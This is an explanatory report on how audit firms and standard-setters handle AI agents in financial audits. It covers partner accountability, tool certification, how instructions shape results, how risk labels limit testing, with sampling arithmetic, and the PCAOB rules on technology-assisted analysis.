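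Liability gives partners a reason to control the work, but also a reason to make their conduct easy to defend, and these can lead to different decisions. If an audit goes wrong, a partner who used the firm's approved agent in the approved way has a good defence, and a better one than a partner who switched it off, spent another £40,000 on staff time and missed a fraud anyway. Liability could therefore encourage a partner to follow the tool rather than question it.

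Having a reason to control the work also doesn't mean that people act on it. Each of the 292 listed-company audits with findings in IFIAR's survey presumably had a partner who was answerable for it. Some of those findings may reflect honest mistakes rather than a lack of control, and the survey does not separate the two. But accountability did not ensure adequate work even when people performed nearly all of it. The argument also depends on the premise that the partner actually controls the work, which a signature cannot establish.

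### When the partner cannot control the tool

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the partner can control the work. When that claim is false, the partner may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases in which a person was blamed for a failure despite having limited control over the automated system involved. The term compares the nearest human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

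One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish also drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

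Something similar could happen in an audit. Suppose a firm tells its teams to use an agent licensed from a supplier. In November the supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent starts to accept delivery notes that it used to refer to a person. At the wholesaler, it accepts several hundred invented sales. The partner sees a summary much like last year's and signs. Under ISQM 1 the firm should have managed the change, and a fair regulator would examine that. But the partner is still accountable for the audit and might take most of the blame for a change that nobody told them about.

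The elements of this example are plausible. The IAASB notes in its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) that several firms have begun to use complex tools, including "black-box" systems, which produce answers in ways that are hard to understand. Suppliers typically limit what they tell firms about how they developed a tool, to protect their intellectual property, so the firms struggle to establish whether it works as intended. This affects smaller firms most because they buy more of their tools from others. The IAASB had heard that some leaders of smaller firms were reluctant to buy tools at all because they feared regulatory scrutiny.

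The comparison with the pilots is imperfect, because they had minutes to act and an engagement partner usually has months. The partner can ask for more evidence, bring in a specialist or delay the opinion, and has far more authority than most operators of automated systems. Partners also commonly share in the profits and decisions of the firm that chose the tool. Elish's idea may better fit a manager or junior who clicked "approve" on an agent's work because the budget allowed no time to do more. The standard would still hold the partner accountable, but the firm might well blame the manager or junior.

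### Can the partner refuse to use it?

One reply is that nobody forces the partner to rely on a tool they do not understand, so a partner who does has chosen to accept the risk, and it is fair to hold them responsible for that choice.

ISA 220 gives this reply considerable support. The partner may use professional judgement to decide whether software is appropriate for the engagement and how the team should use it (paragraph A67). If the resources are inappropriate, the partner must act, for instance by asking the firm for others (paragraph 27). Financial pressure inside the firm does not override this responsibility (paragraph A75). For example, if audit software lacks new procedures for a recently regulated industry, the partner should tell the firm so that it can update the software or supply an alternative (paragraph A77). If the firm does not help, the partner can change the plan for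 supervision and review, seek a later deadline, use the firm's procedure for resolving disagreements, or withdraw from the engagement where the law allows (paragraph A78).

In practice, the partner has less freedom to refuse a tool. The firm may require teams to use its methodology and specific tools (paragraph A69). Refusing a tool also takes time and people, and a firm that has hired fewer juniors because agents do the matching may have nobody to take over the work in February. At the wholesaler, the partner could go back to a sample of invoices or a simple rule-based match, but partners have less choice at other companies. Some practitioners and academics told the IAASB that it can be difficult or impracticable to get enough evidence without technology, for example at online gaming companies or at large banks that estimate loan losses from several IT systems. The IAASB has said it will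 explore requiring auditors to determine when they need technology to meet an audit's objectives, which might eventually make some refusals a breach of the standards.

The harder problem is that a partner needs a reason to refuse. In the November update example, the agent had worked the year before, the firm had approved it, and the summary looked normal. A right to reject the agent would not have helped, because the partner did not know that anything had changed. Refusal also gives the partner control only over whether the agent takes part, not over what it does once it has started.

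The right to refuse makes it fairer to hold partners accountable, but it does not show that they lead the audit. To lead it, the partner or someone on the team must be able to find out what the agent did at this client, change its limits or stop it, and get the evidence another way if necessary, all before the opinion is due. Where these conditions hold, the partner has meaningful control over the work. Paragraph 13 then provides a better argument than liability does, because it requires the partner to have been involved enough to judge the important decisions. A partner has a good claim to have led the audit if they have actually met that requirement, rather than merely being liable for it.

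### The IAASB's response

In June 2025 the IAASB began a project, described in *Technology Quality Management Workstream*, on how firms apply ISA 220 and ISQM 1 to tools that are complex, opaque or hard to interpret. Its working hypothesis was that the existing principles, with some extra support, could be enough to manage the new risks. The board has not proposed to rewrite ISA 220 for AI agents.

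The eight roundtables later that year broadly supported that hypothesis, although participants wanted help with tools that are opaque, adapt over time or give varying results. The IAASB reports that participants shared a vision of agents eventually running the audit process from end to end, while people provide oversight and judgement. Firms had already started to use graded approval, repeated testing and procedures for escalating odd behaviour, but their practices varied widely. Participants also wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently, which matters because a firm has little use for flexible principles if it can't predict how an inspector will read them.

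In December 2025, the IAASB agreed to develop non-authoritative guidance, and a 17-member expert group advises it on this work. Seven members come from audit firms, including all of the Big Four, and others come from regulators such as the FRC, the PCAOB and CPAB, or from software suppliers such as Caseware. This gives the group practical knowledge, but many members work for organisations that the guidance will affect, and the IAASB does not list investors among those represented.

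The result is a series of four guides. The first, on common concepts, is already available, and the IAASB outlines it in *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. This guide explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes the tool's life cycle, and separates the firm's responsibilities from the engagement team's. The IAASB may revise the guide while writing the others. Guide 2, on what firms should do before they deploy a tool, is due in January or February 2027. Guide 4, on monitoring afterwards, should follow in July or August as part of an integrated edition. These dates are subject to the board's approval. Binding changes are more likely to come from separate proposals to revise three standards on audit evidence and responses to risk (ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520), which also address automated tools.

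Guide 3 matters most to the engagement partner, because it will cover how teams use and oversee AI during an audit. The IAASB plans to publish it in April or May 2027. By then, many auditors will have signed their opinions on companies' 2026 accounts, and their firms will have had to decide without it how to supervise the AI agents used in those audits.

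## How the large firms divide work between AI and people

Auditing standards largely leave firms to decide how to divide work between people and AI. The four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) all now use AI agents in some form. They explain fairly well what the agents do, but rarely say who directs them, checks their work or decides what the results mean.

### What the agents do now

EY's audit teams work on a single global platform, Canvas. In April 2026, EY announced that it was adding a group of agents, built on Microsoft's cloud software, to Canvas for 130,000 staff in more than 150 countries (EY, 2026). EY claimed that this immediately put AI into all phases of the audit, but Alkan later reported more modest tasks. The agents can help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients, and answer questions about the audit with references to the sources.

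Most of this work is organising an audit rather than testing the accounts, but review notes are closer to the auditor's judgement. They are the queries a manager traditionally writes on a junior's working papers, such as why the junior accepted an unsigned delivery note. If an agent writes the query, someone still has to decide whether the junior's answer is good enough. EY has not explained whether the agent's notes add to the manager's review or replace part of it.

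Alkan reported that agents for gathering evidence and preparing working papers were due later in 2026. EY does not appear to have announced their release by mid-November, but some teams may already have had them, because EY was piloting similar functions in April. Mark Maurer described those pilots in a Wall Street Journal article that the Controllers Council reprinted. EY's agents make a preliminary selection of items to test and request supporting documents. The client's own agents are to collect and send the documents, and EY's agents then prepare working papers for people to review. The reviewer could therefore be the first person at EY to look at the evidence.

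KPMG (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was adding agents to its platform, Clara, for more than 95,000 auditors. The agents would help with direct tests of balances and transactions. A separate AI engine helps auditors complete disclosure checklists, which set out the information that accounts must contain. A year later, according to Maurer's article, people at KPMG still prompted each agent to do a discrete set of tasks, evaluated the tests, and passed them to other agents.

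PwC has a tool that matches information between two sets of records. Shawn Panson, who leads the firm's US assurance transformation, told Maurer that the tool could process 30 types of document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. PwC is also trying to use agents for harder tests, such as checking whether a company has properly recorded revenue affected by US pharmaceutical rebates. Alkan reports PwC's much broader claim that an "end-to-end, AI-integrated" process will be in place for audits of calendar 2026, but does not list what the process includes.

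Deloitte launched an agentic platform, Zora, in 2025, and its Dutch firm has rolled out an AI tool called Headstart, which the firm wants to use on nearly all statutory audits. Alkan does not describe what either tool does in an audit. According to CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, Will Bible, who leads digital products for Deloitte's audit practice, told the PCAOB's investor advisory group in April 2026 that AI speeds up early steps such as research and data gathering. He said that moving data from a stack of invoices into a spreadsheet had become more efficient.

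Mid-sized firms may be well behind. BDO Canada, which has 465 partners, gave its auditors Microsoft Copilot in 2025 to summarise meetings, according to its 2025–2026 audit quality report, *Sustaining quality through transformation*. The firm also analyses complete sets of client data with a platform called Harmony and pilots tools that match documents, but its work on agents had only reached the proof-of-concept stage. BDO Canada still calls its approach "human-led", the term EY uses for audits with agents built into its platform.

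### Agents that manage other agents

KPMG next plans to automate the hand-offs between agents. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported in April that KPMG would pilot "orchestration agents" as soon as the summer, starting with revenue and physical assets such as equipment and warehouses. An orchestration agent chooses other agents suited to a task and launches the next steps. Maurer reported that one orchestration agent might manage more than 20 others, and that KPMG planned to deploy them fully on certain tests in 2027.

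KPMG aims to remove people from routine testing. The routine tests Maurer lists include payroll, expenses, cash, receivables, purchases of buildings and equipment, the cost of goods sold, and the search for unrecorded liabilities (debts missing from the books). Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's audit chief digital officer, expects "next to no human beings in that bubble". People would still collect data, assess risks and review the testing. In a KPMG presentation covering these areas, routine testing was the only one projected to have no human audit team within two to three years.

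The hand-offs give someone a chance to notice a mistake before another agent relies on it. The wholesaler's £250,000 repair bill, for example, was for work done in December but booked in January. If one agent reads the dates on supplier bills and misreads the date of this work as January, a second agent that looks for bills booked in the wrong year will find nothing wrong. Today, a junior who passes the data between the two agents might spot the error, but with an orchestration agent, the junior might see only a finished test with no exceptions. KPMG could make the orchestration agent wait for a person between the steps, but it does not appear to have published where its agents stop.

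Routine work can also be high-risk. Receivables are on the list, and a company that invents sales often has to invent matching receivables. The search for unrecorded liabilities depends partly on thinking of places where a debt might be missing. Agents may turn out to be good at both tasks, but the work isn't safe to leave unsupervised just because juniors have traditionally done it.

Firms also disagree about which steps need people. In the KPMG presentation, people still took part in data collection, but EY is piloting agents that select items and request the evidence. According to The Irish Times, KPMG went further in a UK trial code-named Project Exponential, in which agents gathered and analysed the data and drafted conclusions.

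KPMG's US firm launched KPMG Clara intelligence on 17 November 2026. Auditors direct and review the system's workflows, which AI agents coordinate. According to KPMG (2026), more than 125 audit teams in the United States and 500 worldwide were involved in 2026. KPMG wants to use the system on all its US audits of private companies in 2027 and to phase it in for public companies. If each of the 500 teams had ten members, about 5,000 people would have been involved, a small part of KPMG's audit workforce.

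The US target is hard to reconcile with the view of Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, that the technology is not yet ready for thousands of audits. Both statements can be true if the US firm means that every private-company audit will use some agents, while Burnet meant audits in which agents work in every phase. In that case, the US target does not show how much work people will hand over to agents.

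Juniors are the most affected. Mackenzie told Maurer that he would no longer hire a graduate to create working papers, and wanted someone who could use AI to understand their findings. Panson said PwC had reduced entry-level hiring by a couple of percentage points, while Bible said AI had not changed Deloitte's workforce much. Marc Welters of the Dutch IT auditors' association told Alkan that juniors would increasingly judge a machine's findings instead of performing the procedures themselves. So the human reviewer that firms promise may often be a fairly new employee who has rarely performed the procedure by hand.

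### The steps that firms keep for people

Sebastian Stöckle, KPMG's global head of audit innovation, told Alkan that "professional judgment remains central". A manager on the wholesaler's audit could not tell from this whether to set the limits for an agent's test, read its working papers or wait for a summary. KPMG says on its US website that agents do "data-intensive procedures" so that auditors can focus on judgement and scepticism. KPMG's *Audit services* adds that people are accountable for the decisions and conclusions. Neither statement identifies a decision that an agent may not make.

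EY is somewhat more specific. Paul Goodhew, its assurance innovation leader, told Alkan that when AI surfaces information, "audit professionals decide whether it is accurate, relevant and appropriate". *Redefining the future of audit for the AI era*, from EY's US firm, similarly describes people as "reviewers and validators of the output". These statements give people a role, but an "audit professional" could be a first-year trainee or a partner. The US firm also limits its agents to "defined tasks" without saying who defines them.

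The clearest statement of which decisions stay with people comes from Deloitte. Bible told the PCAOB's advisory group that he didn't think AI tools could evaluate anomalies yet, and that a person's role in that and in "evaluating primary audit evidence" was not under challenge "at this moment". He was describing what the technology could do in April 2026, not a rule about what Deloitte would allow, and he said that it could change.

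The table below combines these statements by stage. "Not found" means the answer does not appear in the firms' announcements, interviews and reports named here. A firm may have answered elsewhere, for instance in an annual transparency report.

| Stage | What the AI does | Which person acts | What that person decides | Which firm says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Not found | "Leaders" | How risky the engagement is | BDO Canada |
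| Planning | Helps assign tasks (in use) | Not found | Not found | EY, in Alkan |
| Risk assessment | Not found | Auditors (KPMG); senior coaches on selected audits (BDO Canada) | Whether to challenge the team's risk conclusions (BDO Canada); not found for KPMG | KPMG, in Controllers Council; BDO Canada |
| Collecting evidence | Starts client requests (in use); makes a preliminary selection of items (pilot) | Auditors (KPMG); not found for EY | Not found | EY, in Alkan; EY and KPMG, in Controllers Council |
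| Routine testing | Runs separate tests when prompted (in use); runs linked tests (being introduced) | Auditors | Whether a test is satisfactory and which agent gets it next; for linked tests, not found | KPMG, in Controllers Council |
| Harder testing | Tests revenue affected by drug rebates (PwC, being tried) | "A person" (Deloitte) | What an anomaly means and what the evidence is worth (Deloitte) | PwC, in Controllers Council; Deloitte, in CFO Brew |
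| Review of working papers | Raises review notes (in use) | "Audit professionals" | Whether AI-supplied information is accurate, relevant and appropriate | EY, in Alkan |
| Evaluating results | Drafts conclusions (trial) | Staff | Whether to challenge a draft conclusion | KPMG, in The Irish Times |
| Completion | Helps with disclosure checklists (in use) | Auditors | Not found | KPMG |
| Engagement quality review | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
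| Opinion | Not found | An audit partner (trial) | Whether to sign off the audit | KPMG, in The Irish Times |

The column for people mostly lists "auditors" and "staff". The firms identify only one member of an engagement team by rank, the partner who signed off KPMG's trial. None of these firms says who sets materiality when agents are involved, or who decides that a test has produced enough evidence.

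Someone may still do a job where the table has a gap. ISA 220 requires the engagement partner to determine that the evidence is sufficient, whatever a firm chooses to publish, and firms' internal manuals presumably go into more detail than their press releases. But shareholders have no access to those manuals. The empty row for the engagement quality review is a particular concern because the reviewer has to evaluate the team's significant judgements, and would need to know which of them an agent first drafted to do that well.

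### What the firms have shown and what they only claim

The firms have published very little that outsiders could use to test their claims. The most informative evidence is KPMG's UK trial, because it involved a real company and KPMG disclosed a failure. In one area, an agent could not match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in. Staff also directed the agents, checked their work and challenged their conclusions. This describes a division of labour much more clearly than the firms' slogans do.

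The trial still leaves much unknown. Burnet said that the AI went "so much deeper" than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions, but KPMG has not published the questions or said how many cases there were. It would also help to know what the regular team found that the agents missed. Two partners and a director worked on the trial with managers and junior staff, but KPMG declined to give the team's exact size. The same people built the agents in four months, so their hours would be a poor guide to the hours needed for a normal audit. ITPro asked KPMG for more details but had received none by publication.

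PwC has also run several parallel audits, in which it tests AI extensively without relying on it. This is sensible because the firm can compare the agents' results with a conventional audit of the same accounts. Publishing both sets of findings, including the errors found by only one method, would be persuasive, but neither PwC nor KPMG appears to have done so.

Melissa Burgum, the corporate controller at Accenture, told the PCAOB's advisory group that her company's auditors examined all its revenue transactions and used algorithms to pick out unusual ones. She said this reduced sample sizes and produced slightly more findings. She now spends almost a full day each year discussing with the auditors how they used AI. But a client is not well placed to know what its auditors missed, and the algorithms she described may not have been AI agents.

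EY's count of audits and its figure of 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year show how large Canvas is, but not how much of the work agents do. Alkan writes that EY handed part of the work on those entries to agents in April 2026, but does not say how much. PwC's promise about calendar 2026 audits is also hard to assess so far, because most of those audits will finish in 2027.

BDO Canada reports 47,017 partner hours, 175,800 manager hours and 10,810 hours from technical specialists on audit engagements, or about 3.7 manager hours for each partner hour. The figures leave out juniors and do not show what anyone did with the time. But if a firm published such figures every year alongside its use of agents, readers could see whether senior people were spending more or less time on audits as agents took over the testing.

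### The forecast of 20 to 30% by 2029

Maurer's article of 10 April 2026 reports a forecast that agents will do 20 to 30% of a typical audit by 2029. It attributes the forecast to "some Big Four firm leaders" without naming them or saying how many there were. The article describes the percentage as essentially the share of human effort that agents will remove. This seems closest to a share of hours, but the article does not specify hours, tasks or cost, and it gives no starting figure or method.

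The share of an audit done by AI agents depends heavily on whether it is measured in hours, cost or tasks. Suppose the wholesaler's audit takes 1,000 hours. Juniors work 600 of them and cost the firm £50 an hour, managers work 300 at £120, and the partner works 100 at £300, so the total cost is £96,000. If agents remove 25% of the hours, all from juniors, the firm saves £12,500, or 13% of the cost. To save 25% of the cost from junior work alone, agents would have to remove 480 hours, which is nearly half the audit and four-fifths of the juniors' time. Counting tasks would produce another figure, because matching 40,000 sales and setting materiality could each count as one task.

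The forecast also treats agents' work as work that people no longer do, but some of it will be work that nobody did before. If an agent checks all the wholesaler's sales and refers 120 of them to a person who spends half an hour on each, the referrals take 60 hours, which could easily be more than the old sample took. Bible expects AI to increase the amount of material auditors have to deal with. Agents could therefore perform a quarter of an audit while human effort falls by much less than that, or even rises.

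Audit fees are also an unreliable guide to how many hours people work. KPMG acknowledged "clear time-saving opportunities" in its UK trial but declined to say whether these would lower its fees, although KPMG International had negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper. Goodhew expects audit pricing to move from hourly rates towards models based on factors such as risk, complexity and value, which would make fee changes an even weaker indicator of hours worked.

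The forecast is also easy to confuse with KPMG's own timetable. Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine Testing Off to AI* takes the same article to mean that agents will perform all of KPMG's routine testing by about 2029. Both predictions could come true if routine testing makes up 20 to 30% of the effort in a typical audit, but the article does not connect them. A firm could also cut human effort by 20 to 30% by removing a little from every stage, including the risk assessment that KPMG says it will leave to people.

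## Before the tool runs: approval, instructions and risk assessment

Before a tool produces its first result on an audit, people make decisions that limit what it can find. Somebody at the firm approves the tool, somebody on the engagement team judges that it suits the client, and somebody writes its instructions. If the tool sorts items by risk, somebody also sets the score below which auditors may never look at an item. Some of these people work in a central department and know nothing about the client.

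### How firms approve a tool

Before audit teams may use a tool, their firm tests it and decides whether it is reliable and suitable. Firms call this approval process certification. The most detailed public account is the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covers the six largest UK audit firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The regulator asked the firms for information in April 2024, met each of them that summer, read their policies and looked at a small sample of tools. It wanted to understand the firms' processes, not to test the tools itself.

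A central team usually certifies tools, and in most of the six firms the global network defines the process for every country. Some UK firms put a tool through a full UK certification even if the network had already approved it, while others did no further testing. The FRC considered a UK check effective because data confidentiality and audit methods can raise issues specific to the UK. Approval typically required agreement from the tool's owner, the audit business and the team that writes the firm's audit methodology.

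All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for instance by comparing its output with the expected output or by reading its code. Many then tried it on a few live audits, and some chose lower-risk clients. Starting with these clients is safe, but it gives a firm little evidence of how the tool will perform on a difficult one. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), issued alongside the review, describes an imaginary firm that tests a tool on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Using real data requires permission from the companies they came from. With synthetic data, the tester can plant errors and know exactly how many the tool should find.

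The firms' practices varied more in the details:

| Practice | Firms, out of six |
|---|---|
| Had a process for certifying tools before use | 6 |
| Covered the IT controls supporting a tool in the certification form | 3 |
| Recorded a tool's limits in the certification form | 2 |
| Asked tool owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed | 2 |
| Recertified every tool at least once every three years | 1 |
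| Formally measured the effect of tools on audit quality | 0 |

The other four firms said they told teams about a tool's limits through training and guidance where relevant. Some tools did not go through central certification, including certain tools that predated the process, tools that only a few teams used, and analyses that a team built for one client. Teams normally assessed their own analyses on a form, but the FRC found that some forms did not make clear whether teams had to complete them.

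The review contains little about generative AI or agents. In 2024 the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids, and the AI in their audit procedures was mostly machine learning used to find unusual transactions. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not address the additional risks of AI and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make those changes as soon as possible because audit teams were already using such tools. It is not clear from the FRC's later publications whether the firms made the changes before they introduced agents.

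The FRC's March 2026 guidance describes what certifying an AI tool could involve. It assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so a language model certified to summarise board minutes would need separate certification to review contracts. Firms usually can't inspect a supplier's training data, so testing the output matters more. The FRC suggests testing ordinary, unusual and diverse cases, as well as cases that target known weaknesses such as overconfidence. In one hypothetical example, a firm includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

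The error rate a firm can accept when approving a tool depends partly on how thoroughly people will check its output. In the FRC's example, a firm can accept a higher error rate from a tool that summarises board minutes because the auditor must also read the minutes. This is reasonable, but it makes the approval conditional on that reading, so a busy team that reads only the summary is using the tool in a way the firm never approved.

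### When a firm tests again, and what it measures

Most of the six firms recertified a tool only when it changed, but the FRC found that their way of noticing changes was generally informal and relied on the tool's owner. An owner usually helps to approve changes made by the firm but may not hear about changes made by a supplier, as in the earlier example of the November update. A three-year limit would eventually catch such a change, though possibly only after two or three audits of the same company.

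A firm can avoid some of this problem by freezing a model before teams use it, as the imaginary firm in *AI in audit* does. This isn't possible if a supplier controls the updates. If a supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. The 2026 guidance adds other possible reasons to recertify, including a materially different use, poor performance in practice and a change in auditing standards.

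The most serious gap described in the review is that the firms did not formally measure how tools affect audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one firm reported usage against targets. A usage target encourages teams to run a tool whether or not it improves their audits. The firms told the FRC that they wanted better monitoring, and some already considered tools when they investigated the causes of poor audits.

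In the firms' defence, the effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many misstatements an audit missed. But a firm could at least record how often the items a tool flagged contained errors, and how often a random check of unflagged items found one. Without the second figure, the firm can't estimate how many errors the tool misses.

The review also covers only large firms, which preferred to build tools themselves or obtain them from their networks. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Artificial intelligence in audit work* (2026) that interest in AI is growing among firms that do not audit public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. It tells these firms that clear policies, training and oversight are essential. Many of these firms will have to buy their tools, and the FRC accepts that a buyer may rely on an independent assurance report if the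 supplier will not provide enough information. The report can help show that the tool works as intended, but the firm still has to decide whether the intended purpose matches its own use.

### Whether the tool suits this client

A certified tool can be unsuitable for a particular client, often because of the client's own systems. *Audit Practice Guidance No. 1 of 2025*, issued in December 2025 by Singapore's Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), highlights what firms should consider when they assess and monitor the risks that technology creates for their quality management. It also explains how understanding a client's IT helps auditors assess risks and design tests.

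ACRA followed it in October 2026 with guidance on the responsible use of AI in auditors' daily work. *Singapore’s ACRA issues guidance on responsible use of AI in audits* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the guidance covers subjects such as professional judgement, accountability and confidentiality, using examples drawn from real incidents and "reflective questions". ACRA said its list of considerations was not complete and that auditors should consider other issues relevant to their work. The reflective questions may help a conscientious auditor, but they don't determine who must decide that a tool is suitable.

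*AI in audit* gives a more concrete example from the UK, in which an imaginary firm audits a listed retailer. The firm has built a tool to find unusual journals (ledger entries), some of which might be fraudulent. It requires teams to use the tool if the data are good enough and other procedures have not already reduced the fraud risk to an acceptably low level. The team therefore checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, and that each entry includes details such as the time, the value and the person who posted it. It records that the conditions are met before it runs the tool.

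Teams need to take particular care that the data is complete. If the retailer's finance department exports the ledger without the entries that managers posted after the year-end, the tool can examine every journal in the file and find nothing unusual, but the team will not have tested the missing entries. All six firms in the thematic review made engagement teams responsible for checking the data, but the FRC noted that some certification documents did not make this responsibility explicit.

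### Writing the instructions

A suitable tool with good data can still produce a misleading answer if its instructions are wrong. In an example from the FRC, an auditor tells a tool to compare a company's controls with certain criteria, one at a time, and then combine the results into an overall evaluation. The auditor does not tell it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, or for controls that depend on each other. The overall evaluation may therefore make the controls look more effective than they are.

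Suppose the wholesaler has three controls over payments. Payments above £10,000 need a second employee's approval, someone else checks changes to suppliers' bank details, and another employee compares the ledger with the bank statement every month. The tool rates each control as well designed. But all three depend on the same system, and the finance manager, who sets its permissions, could disable them all by giving one dishonest employee access to every step.

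A reviewer who compared the tool's three assessments with the company's documents would find all three correct. The mistake is in the instructions. Better instructions would require the tool to identify who performs each control, which system it uses and who can change the permissions, and then which single person or failure could defeat more than one control. An auditor would need to know already that controls can fail together to request this. Writing the instructions is therefore part of the audit judgement, even if it takes only two minutes.

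Instructions can also be too vague. If an auditor simply asks a tool to summarise a long loan agreement, the tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, including the few clauses that could force the company to repay the loan early. Supporting documents can also lead to poor output. The FRC describes an auditor who uploads last year's memo, which contains outdated facts about the company, and gets an output that omits important considerations.

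A firm can reduce these risks by making its teams choose from a library of instructions that specialists have written and tested. In the FRC's example of board minutes, an auditor who wants to change the wording can consult a central technical team. This gives teams less flexibility, since no library can cover every client. But if teams write their own instructions, the firm's earlier tests provide less evidence about how the tool will perform, and people may need to review its output more extensively. The FRC suggests that tighter control may be appropriate when small changes in wording affect performance or when reviewers may not reliably notice errors.

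A library of standard instructions also changes who directs the work. A specialist in head office may have decided what the tool should look for, while the engagement partner only chose to run it. People are still in charge of the task, but the partner can claim to have directed it only if the team knows what the instructions leave out and has decided that those omissions don't matter for the client.

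### What a "low risk" label removes from the audit

Risk assessment determines where people look. A tool that sorts transactions by risk can therefore influence an audit more than a tool that tests them, even if the sorting tool only produces a list of labels. In the FRC's contracts example, the tool selects contracts by comparing their risk scores with a threshold that technical teams set centrally. All else being equal, a lower threshold would give people more contracts to review.

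A hypothetical manufacturer has annual sales of £500 million and audit materiality of £5 million. A tool scores every sale and labels £470 million of sales "low risk". The audit team examines only the remaining £30 million. If the unexamined sales are overstated by 1.1%, the error is £5.17 million, which is above materiality.

The tool may have sorted the sales fairly well. Suppose that 10% of the flagged sales by value are also wrong, about nine times the rate in the low-risk group. The team finds these errors, which total £3 million, and the company corrects them. The £5.17 million of error in the low-risk group remains because nobody tested those sales. Each one was less likely to be wrong than a flagged sale, but there were so many that they contained most of the error. Materiality applies to the total error, which the tool's labels don't measure because they only compare one sale with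 another.

The team can test the low-risk group by sampling it. One method is monetary-unit sampling, which treats every pound of sales as a separate item. The team selects pounds at random and examines the whole invoice that contains each one. An invoice for £100,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for £1,000.

The number of selections depends on two choices. The tolerable error is the largest total error that the team could accept in the group, here £5 million. The confidence level is the probability that the sample would reveal a problem of that size. At 95% confidence, if the error were £5 million, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong item. If the team expects to find no errors, the calculation is:

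3.0 × £470 million ÷ £5 million = 282 selections

The factor of 3.0 follows from the probability of missing every error. An error of £5 million is 1.06% of £470 million, so a randomly selected pound has a 98.94% chance of being correct. The chance that all 282 selected pounds are correct is 0.9894 to the power of 282, or about 5%. The method assumes that the auditor recognises an error on seeing one, which a good forgery might prevent. It is also poor at finding unrecorded sales, because the sample is drawn only from recorded ones.

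If all 282 selections are correct, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the low-risk group is not overstated by more than £5 million. One wholly invented sale in the sample would raise that upper limit to about £7.9 million, because the factor for one error is about 4.74. The team would then have to do more work before accepting the figure.

Using the whole of materiality as the tolerable error keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves no room for errors in the rest of the accounts, so a real audit would need a lower figure. If the team used 75% of materiality, as in the earlier wholesaler example, the tolerable error would be £3.75 million and the sample would rise to 376. An error rate of 0.8% in the low-risk group would be enough to exceed that limit.

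On these figures, the tool may save little work. Without it, the same formula would give 300 selections from all £500 million of sales. The labels reduce this by only 18, and the team also has to examine £30 million of flagged sales. To save much more, the team has to use the labels as evidence, because auditors can accept less confidence from a sample if other evidence supports the same conclusion. At 80% confidence, the factor is about 1.6 and the team needs only about 150 selections. The team then needs a good reason to believe the labels. The firm's tests on other companies' data provide some reason, but a record of few errors in random samples from this client's low-risk sales would provide a better one.

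The imaginary firm in the contracts example does rely on its tool's sorting. It sets the threshold according to how well the tool identified risky contracts in testing, how thoroughly people will examine the selected ones, and what other procedures will show about revenue. Its auditors need not sample the contracts below the threshold, but while testing the riskier ones they must stay alert for signs that the tool has sorted the others wrongly. This seems defensible where other procedures cover the same revenue. If the manufacturer's auditors had no such procedures, staying alert while examining £30 million of sales would reveal very little about the other £470 million.

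Alertness can still be useful, as the retailer's journals show. The tool flagged some entries because their amounts were uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The team found that the amounts were correct, then realised that the unflagged journals with the same description might be the odd ones. It examined those too and found that their descriptions were wrong but the transactions were genuine. The FRC also points out a more basic limit of such tools, that entries consistently posted to unusual accounts may not stand out. A fraud that a company repeats every month could look normal. The imaginary firm therefore runs fixed rules alongside the AI to pick out suspicious combinations of accounts.

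### The American rules on items that a tool selects

The United States has binding rules on part of this problem. In June 2024 the PCAOB (2024) adopted amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the use of technology-based tools to analyse electronic information. They mainly change two standards from 2010, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on responding to risks. The PCAOB wanted to reduce the risk that an auditor who uses such analysis will give an opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence.

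For a test of details, which examines individual transactions or balances, the auditor must investigate the items that the analysis identifies for further work and evaluate any misstatements among them. Williams, the board's chair at the time, warned in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that an auditor who fails to investigate such items properly may miss misstatements. At the manufacturer, an American team would have to investigate the £30 million of flagged sales before it could treat the test as complete. If it found that an out-of-date price list had caused some of the errors, it would also need to consider whether the same list had affected the low-risk sales.

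The amendments also cover the input. Williams said they address the risk that auditors rely on electronic information that came from a third party through the company, without properly evaluating it. For example, someone could have altered a bank's file before the client's finance department forwarded it. She said they also address the risk that some auditors may avoid technology-assisted analysis, even where it would be a more effective way to obtain evidence, because they are concerned that it may not be appropriate under the existing standards.

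The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, as the SEC, the US securities regulator, confirms in its order on the rules. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under the amendments covers its 2026 accounts and will normally finish in 2027. Inspectors will therefore have few completed audits on which to judge compliance before then.

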